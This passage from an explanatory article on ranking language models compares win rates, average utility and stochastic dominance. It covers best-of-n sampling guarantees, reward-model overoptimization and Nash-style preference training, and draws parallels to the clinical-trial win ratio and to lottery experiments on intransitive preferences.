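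After three rounds, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. In most of the main experiments, GPT-4o was the teacher, the judge during training and the judge of the final results, which may have inflated the gains. Each result comes from a single run in 2024.

These gains are weak evidence about the value of a Nash equilibrium. Tsai and colleagues state that the practical version doesn't inherit the theory's guarantees. The judge gives each answer a single rating, so the pairs chosen from one set of ratings can't form a cycle. The method therefore never uses its ability to handle cycles, which is supposed to distinguish it from a reward model. The main test also measured win rates against fixed opponents, whereas an equilibrium policy is meant to do at least as well as any opponent it faces.

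Tsai and colleagues also ran six alternatives, including DPO on a fixed set of comparisons. Two left the model worse than it started: SPPO, which also aims for a Nash equilibrium, and online DPO, which collects new comparisons during training. The researchers did only a limited search for good settings for these two and draw no conclusions about either. In a separate set of runs, leaving out the teacher's answers, leaving out pairs from earlier rounds, and using only pairs in which the teacher's answer won each reduced the final win rate by 6 to 10 points. Varying the number of answers per prompt from one to seven changed the win rate by at most 2.1 points.

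### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also improve a model's answers without retraining it. In best-of-n sampling, the model generates n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

If ties never occur, the returned answer beats a single new draw from the same model with probability n/(n + 1), as judged by the same reward model. The new draw and the n candidates are n + 1 independent draws from one distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best. The single draw wins only if it is the best of all, which has probability 1/(n + 1). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that n/(n + 1) is an upper limit when answers can repeat. They also show that the divergence from the original model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n:

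| n | Win rate without ties | Maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 3.62 |

Repeated answers lower the win rate because they cause ties. If a model gives two answers, one good and one bad, with equal probability, best-of-two has a win rate of 0.625 against a single draw. With unlimited draws, the win rate only approaches 0.75, because half of the single draws are also good.

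The formula n/(n + 1) doesn't involve the utilities. If a model's best and worst answers differ in utility by only 0.01, best-of-100 wins 99% of the time but raises the average utility by at most 0.01. If the utilities vary greatly, the same win rate may come with a large improvement.

Best-of-n can also change the order of different models. When each model in the three-model example draws two answers and returns the better one, it gives its best answer with probability 5/9, its middle answer with probability 3/9 and its worst with probability 1/9. The win rates become:

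| Matchup | One draw each | Best of two each |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 5/9 ≈ 0.56 | 49/81 ≈ 0.60 |
| B against C | 5/9 ≈ 0.56 | 57/81 ≈ 0.70 |
| A against C | 4/9 ≈ 0.44 | 48/81 ≈ 0.59 |

When each model draws two answers and keeps the better one, the cycle disappears and the order becomes A, B, C. Drawing twice gives more weight to each model's best answer, which is worth 9 for A, 8 for B and 7 for C. C gains least because its advantage was that its worst answer was better than A's or B's. A and B still tie on average utility, at 6.56, even though A beats B, while C averages 5.89. A ranking based on single answers may therefore not apply to a product that generates several candidates for each reply.

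Best-of-n is better suited to raising the win rate than to raising average reward. Without ties, best-of-two has a win rate of 0.667 over the original model, and no policy with the same divergence can exceed about 0.676. For average reward, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which best-of-n is far from the best possible trade-off with divergence until n reaches about 50. This happens because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while the policy with the best trade-off also uses their sizes.

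All of this assumes the reward model ranks the answers correctly. If its scores were unrelated to the true utilities, best-of-n would still win n/(n + 1) of the comparisons when judged by those scores, but only half when judged by the utilities.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a milder version of this problem in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*. They stored 512 answers from each of three language models to 1,319 mathematics problems with known solutions, and used a reward model to choose the highest-scoring of n answers. As n increased, the average score of the chosen answers kept rising, but the share of correct answers rose at first and then fell, because larger samples were more likely to include a wrong answer that the reward model overrated. They recommend choosing n by estimating accuracy from answers whose correctness is known,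 and drawing only one answer unless the estimated improvement clearly exceeds the statistical uncertainty.

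## Should models be ranked by win rate, average utility or dominance?

J beats L in 11/18 of comparisons, L has the higher average utility, and neither dominates the other. Which model is better therefore depends on the measure. Votes are enough to calculate a win rate, but an average also requires a utility scale. First-order dominance requires no scale but often leaves two models unranked.

### What votes alone can support

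The main argument for win rates is that they add nothing to the votes. Zhang and Ranganath make this precise with the two conditions described earlier, which they call preference-consistency (for single answers) and prevalence-consistency (for weighted averages of mixtures).

The first condition rules out evaluations in which a model could score well while giving only answers that raters reject. The second requires the evaluation to weight answers by how often the model gives them. Zhang and Ranganath use ranking accuracy as an example of a measure that fails the second condition. It is usually measured on stored pairs of answers, and a model can rank a pair correctly while almost never giving either answer.

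The theorem follows quickly. Prevalence-consistency lets us split any evaluation into single prompts and single pairs of answers, and preference-consistency fixes the value of each pair. The evaluation must therefore be

E[h(P(y is preferred to y₀))],

where y is the model's answer, y₀ is the opponent's answer to the same prompt, and h is any strictly increasing function. If h(p) = p, this is the ordinary win rate. Zhang and Ranganath call the opponent the anchor.

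The theorem does not specify h or the anchor, and changing either can change the ranking. Suppose a Bradley-Terry rater with b = 1 compares J with L. J's ordinary win rate is 0.548, so J is ahead. If h is the log-odds, each pair of answers contributes the difference between their utilities, so the evaluation is 4 − 5 = −1 and L is ahead. Both evaluations meet the theorem's conditions and use the same preferences.

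With such a rater, choosing the log-odds amounts to ranking by average utility, so the theorem doesn't determine whether to use win rates or averages. If the rater is perfect and ties never occur, every preference probability is 0 or 1, so any h with finite values at those two points gives the same order as the ordinary win rate.

The anchor is easy to choose when the models are being compared with a specific alternative. For example, a developer deciding whether to replace its current model can use that model as the anchor. A general leaderboard has no obvious anchor, and in the three-model example each choice of anchor gives a different order.

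Win rates also have a statistical advantage, because one extreme answer can greatly change an average but can hardly move a win rate. In *Why there's no such thing as an ordinal test*, Lumley quotes a result comparing the Wilcoxon test with the t-test, the standard test for comparing averages. In large samples from any distribution with finite variance, the Wilcoxon test is at least 0.864 times as efficient as the t-test, so it needs at most about 16% more data, and it can need far less when extreme values are common.

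Lumley points out that this result assumes the two distributions differ only by a shift. In that case, win rates and averages rank them the same way. When the distributions differ in shape, as J's and L's do, the two tests measure different things, so precision is a poor reason for choosing between them.

### Every consistent ranking makes trade-offs

Against a fixed anchor, each answer has a score, which is its chance of beating the anchor's answer. We can use these scores to see what an improvement is worth in the three-model example:

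| Improvement | With A as anchor | With B as anchor | With C as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 4 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| From 6 to 8 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Suppose an update raises some of a model's answers from 2 to 4 and lowers equally many from 8 to 6. The update looks like an improvement with A as the anchor and a regression with B, while with C the two changes cancel out. *Rock, paper, scissors, Wilcoxon test* describes this defect, in which the weight of gains relative to losses depends on the opponent.

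Even a more sophisticated comparison must have an exchange rate. Lumley and Gillen proved that, under mild conditions, any rule that ranks all distributions transitively must reduce each one to a single number and compare the numbers. The economist Gérard Debreu had proved a similar result for preferences.

Lumley's outline of the proof starts by grouping all the distributions that the rule ranks as equal. Transitivity puts these groups in a single order. We can then label them with real numbers, unless there are too many groups to fit on the number line.

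The blog post *A transitive test is a test for a univariate parameter* gives an example of a transitive rule that can't be reduced to comparing a single score. The rule compares lower quartiles and uses upper quartiles only to break ties. To reproduce its ranking, a score would need a separate interval on the number line for each possible lower quartile, with room for all the upper quartiles that can go with it. Each interval would contain a different fraction, but there are more possible lower quartiles than fractions, so no such score exists. The post describes three other kinds of exception, all stranger than this one. A rule avoids them all if it ranks every pair, responds continuously to changes in the distributions, and meets some technical conditions.

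For a fixed list of models, the theorem is trivial because each model's position in the ranking is already a number. The theorem matters for a rule that must work for any model, because each model's number then can't depend on the other models in the comparison. Head-to-head win rates can form cycles, so no such numbers can always match which model wins more often.

The theorem doesn't require the number to be an average. It could be a median, for example. *Rock, paper, scissors, Wilcoxon test* goes further and says that a consistent ranking requires a score for each observation. That does follow if we also require a mixture of two models to get the weighted average of their numbers, as prevalence-consistency does. A model is a mixture of its answers, so its number must then be

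E[g(u)],

the average of some score g for an answer of utility u. Average utility uses g(u) = u. A win rate against a fixed anchor uses the chance of beating that anchor. If g is 1 for acceptable answers and 0 for the rest, the number is the share of acceptable answers. Choosing a measure of this kind means choosing g.

Lumley concludes that the choice depends on values and that we can't make it from the data alone. In one of his examples, preventive medicine such as inhaled steroids for asthma can raise the median cost of care while lowering the average. Suppose a preventive drug costs $100 per patient and avoids a $10,000 hospital stay for one patient in 20. Without the drug, the median cost is $0 and the average is $500. With it, both are $100. Not using the drug is cheaper for 95% of patients, but an insurer that pays for all of them saves $400 per patient by providing it.

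### Adding up many answers

Someone who uses a model every day is in the insurer's position, because gains and losses add up over many answers. Suppose we draw several independent answers from J and from L and compare the totals:

| Answers from each model | Chance that L's total is higher, counting ties as half |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 100 | 99% |

L loses most single comparisons, but when each model gives two answers, L more often has the higher total utility. After n answers each, L's expected lead is n, and the standard deviation of the difference is about 4.4√n. The expected lead grows faster than the standard deviation, so the model with the higher average becomes almost certain to have the higher total as n grows.

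We can often rank models by average utility without knowing exact values, although the usual objection is that nobody knows the scale. Votes alone may not settle the ranking, since the relabelling example showed that the same votes can be compatible with A, B or C having the highest average. But a lower bound on one utility can be enough. With the other utilities unchanged, L has a higher average than J whenever L's best answer is worth more than 8. Someone who is sure that the answer is worth at least 10 can rank the two models without deciding between 10 and 1,000.

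People in other fields put numbers on ordered categories. Lumley shows one scale for self-rated health on which "excellent" is worth 96, "very good" 93, "good" 76, "fair" 35 and "poor" 19, with death at 0. Moving from "good" to "fair" lowers the score by 41 points, while moving from "excellent" to "very good" lowers it by only 3. These numbers are explicit, so people can dispute them directly.

Adding utilities also assumes that a gain on one answer can make up for a loss on another. However, if a model recommends a fatal dose to a patient, its good recipes don't make up for that. Evaluators can represent this by giving the fatal answer a very low utility, but they have to decide how low.

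### Dominance and its approximations

Dominance avoids the choice of a utility scale by requiring one model's average utility to be at least as high as the other's on every scale that keeps the answers in the same order. If one model dominates another, people who agree only on that order can therefore agree on the ranking.

However, dominance leaves many pairs unranked, including all three pairs in the three-model example. Lumley notes that, in practice, only families of distributions that vary in a single dimension are fully ordered.

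A weaker condition, second-order dominance, ranks more pairs. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, use it to compare language models. One model second-order dominates another if the average of its worst answers is at least as high, whether we look at the worst 1%, the worst half or any other share. Every risk-averse person then prefers it, meaning anyone for whom each extra unit of utility matters less than the last. For the three-model example, we can add up each model's answers from the worst:

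| | Worst answer | Worst two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 15 |

C second-order dominates both A and B, even though B beats C head to head. Neither A nor B second-order dominates the other. Second-order dominance depends partly on the utility scale. If the 9 becomes 90, C no longer dominates A, because A's average is much higher.

Real samples rarely show perfect dominance, so Nitsure and colleagues also allow small violations. For first-order dominance, we can sort both models' answers and compare them position by position. The violation ratio is the sum of the squared gaps where the supposedly better model is behind, divided by the sum of all squared gaps. B is behind A by 1 on both its worst and best answers and ahead by 2 on the middle one, so the ratio for B dominating A is (1 + 1)/(1 + 4 + 1) = 1/3.

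The ratio is also 1/3 for A dominating C and for C dominating B. One of the thresholds that Nitsure and colleagues tested accepts ratios up to 0.4. Under that threshold, B approximately dominates A, A approximately dominates C, and C approximately dominates B, which is the win-rate cycle in reverse. Approximate dominance can therefore lack the transitivity that makes exact dominance attractive.

Nitsure and colleagues recognize that a single threshold may not give a consistent ranking, so they rank models by their average violation ratio against all the others. In the three-model example, all the models tie on the first-order version. On the second-order version, C comes first, and A and B tie. The averages still depend on which models are included, as in a round robin.

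In one experiment, Nitsure and colleagues compared 12 language models on 5,000 instructions, using eight automatic measures of how well each answer matched the expected one. Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate but close to last in the dominance rankings. They attribute its low position in the dominance rankings to its long tail of very bad answers.

They also checked their method against ChatGPT's ratings of the same answers. Their ranking had a Kendall correlation of about 0.7 to 0.75 with ChatGPT's, and mean win rate agreed less well. But they used second-order dominance to turn ChatGPT's ratings into a ranking, which may have favoured their method. They converted each automatic measure to a percentile among all the models' answers before combining the measures. Percentiles keep only the order, so they don't show whether the worst answers were slightly worse than the rest or disastrous.

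A second experiment tested five models from 2023 for toxic language. Each model wrote ten completions for each of about 20,000 prompts, half of them toxic, so the distributions here came partly from sampling. First-order and second-order rankings agreed on the combined set of prompts, with MPT-30B the least toxic and Llama 2 70B the most.

Combining several measures into one score can hide how they are related. Two models might be wrong equally often and unsafe equally often, but differ in how often one answer is both. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that keeps the measures separate. Under this stricter definition, one model dominates another if we can match their outcomes so that the first is at least as good on every measure in every match. The test also allows approximate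 dominance, since exact dominance on many measures is hard to achieve.

### The dispute over the win ratio

Medical researchers have had a similar argument about the win ratio, introduced for clinical trials in 2012. A kidney trial might compare every treated patient with every control patient and pick the winner of each pair by the first outcome on which they differ: survival, then the need for dialysis or a transplant, then how fast kidney function declined.

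Supporters value this order of priority because an ordinary combined outcome often counts only a patient's first event, so a hospital stay can count as much as a death. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* calls ranking outcomes by clinical importance the method's main strength, and adds that the method can include repeated events and quality-of-life scores.

*Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* (Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra, 2023) objects that the win ratio ignores ties and gives each component equal weight. Suppose treated patients win 2% of comparisons, control patients win 1%, and the rest are ties. The win ratio is 2, but the win rate with ties counted as half a win is only 0.505.

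Thomsen, Gasparyan and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case of the problem with margins in *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints*. If every treated patient lives slightly longer but suffers a severe complication that no control patient has, the treatment wins every comparison. They also illustrate intransitivity with three treatments whose patient outcomes are the same nine numbers as in the three-model example. Each treatment has a win ratio of 5/4 = 1.25 against the next.

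The win ratio also depends on how much patients' outcomes vary. Thomsen and colleagues consider a treatment that raises a normally distributed outcome by 1 on average. The win ratio is 3.17 if the standard deviation in each group is 1, but 1.76 if it is 2. Measurement error adds to the variation, so a less precise instrument gives the same treatment a lower win ratio.

Another of their examples shows that the win rate depends on who is compared with whom. Three patients would have outcomes of 1, 3 and 5 with a treatment and 6, 2 and 4 without it. Two of the three do better with the treatment, but a random treated patient beats a random untreated one in only three of nine comparisons. A trial can't observe the same patient with and without the treatment. This difficulty doesn't arise with language models, because two models can answer the same prompt.

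Demler and Demler defend measures that can form cycles. They imagine two trials with the same median survival times, one with a cycle and one without. They argue that the cycle shows that there is no clear winner, which can't be seen from the medians, and recommend reporting win ratios alongside traditional measures. Win ratios give useful information about how often each treatment wins. But a cycle doesn't show that the treatments are about equally good, since one may have a far higher average.

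Despite these objections, Thomsen and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved two heart drugs after trials that used this kind of analysis. They accept the win ratio as a test of whether a treatment has any effect, but question it as a measure of the effect's size. They recommend reporting each component separately and not combining outcomes of very different severity.

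### Do people choose the likelier winner?

If people generally preferred whichever option was more likely to turn out better, win rates would predict their choices even when margins mattered. Butler and Pogrebna tested whether people choose this way, using 100 students and 11 sets of three lotteries, including one control set. Each lottery had three equally likely prizes. The students made every pairwise choice twice, and one randomly selected question determined each student's payment.

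One set contained these lotteries:

| Lottery | Prizes in pounds | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | 15, 15, 3 | 11 |
| Y | 10, 10, 10 | 10 |
| Z | 27, 5, 5 | 12.33 |

X beats Y with probability 2/3, Y beats Z with probability 2/3, and Z beats X with probability 5/9. A person who always chose the more likely winner would therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

Many students chose in a circle, but mostly in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Excluding the control, about 26% of the patterns were cycles, with about 19% going against the predicted direction and 7% following it. In the first round with the lotteries above, 59 students chose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, and none made the predicted cycle.

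Some of these cycles could be mistakes, and majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Birnbaum's (2020) *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* allowed for both possibilities by using the repeated questions to estimate error rates. Three of the 11 sets still showed convincing evidence of intransitive preferences, all in the opposite direction. On average, an estimated 18% of participants had that pattern. Birnbaum rejected the likelier-winner rule as a description of how people choose.

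In *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, Butler (2020) accepted that the evidence for the opposite cycles was stronger, but replied that the study had not predicted a direction because its lotteries also resembled bets known to produce cycles the other way. He maintained that transitivity can lead to worse choices for someone who wants to get the larger payment more often, as in the fund manager example.

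*Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021), a follow-up study, presented each choice 60 times over 30 sessions. Seven of the 22 participants showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least some of the time, while most were consistent with transitivity.

One explanation for the opposite cycles is that people expect to regret missing a big prize, so they give extra weight to large differences. Birnbaum describes a family of rules in which each difference between outcomes counts in proportion to its size raised to a power β. As β approaches 0, every difference counts the same, which gives the likelier-winner rule. At β = 1, the rule maximizes expected utility. Above 1, large differences count more than proportionally, which can produce the opposite cycles.

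Choices between small cash prizes may not predict how people choose between language models. But these experiments give no reason to assume that users care only about which answer is better, and several results suggest that people give large differences extra weight.

### Matching the measure to the decision

When only winning a single contest matters, the right measure is the chance of winning. This is the pairwise win rate against one known rival, or the chance of coming first against several. Suppose three brokers each hold one of the three portfolios described earlier, and the fund manager rewards only the best performer. Portfolio A comes first with probability 4/9, C with probability 3/9 and B with probability 2/9. A broker choosing first should take A, even though C beats A head to head.

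Average utility is usually the better guide for repeated use, provided gains on some answers can make up for losses on others. Time saved or money earned may provide a natural scale. If the scale is uncertain, developers can calculate the averages under several plausible scales and see whether the order changes. This check is unnecessary when one model dominates the other. Lumley suggests choosing a summary by asking what we care about and what is likely to be affected, and considering ease of estimation only as a fallback.

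Rare, severe failures need a separate measure. If one in 1,000 of a model's answers becomes the worst possible, its win rate falls by at most 0.001. Its average utility may fall much further, by about 10 if each failure lowers utility by 10,000 units, but that figure depends on the size of that loss, which people may not agree on. Measuring the failure rate requires only a definition of failure. In the earlier example of dangerous doses, A and B each fail a third of the time and C never does.

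Measuring a low failure rate takes many answers. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 answers, we would need about 3,000 independent answers with no failures. That is roughly ten times the 310 comparisons needed to distinguish a win rate of 5/9 from 1/2.
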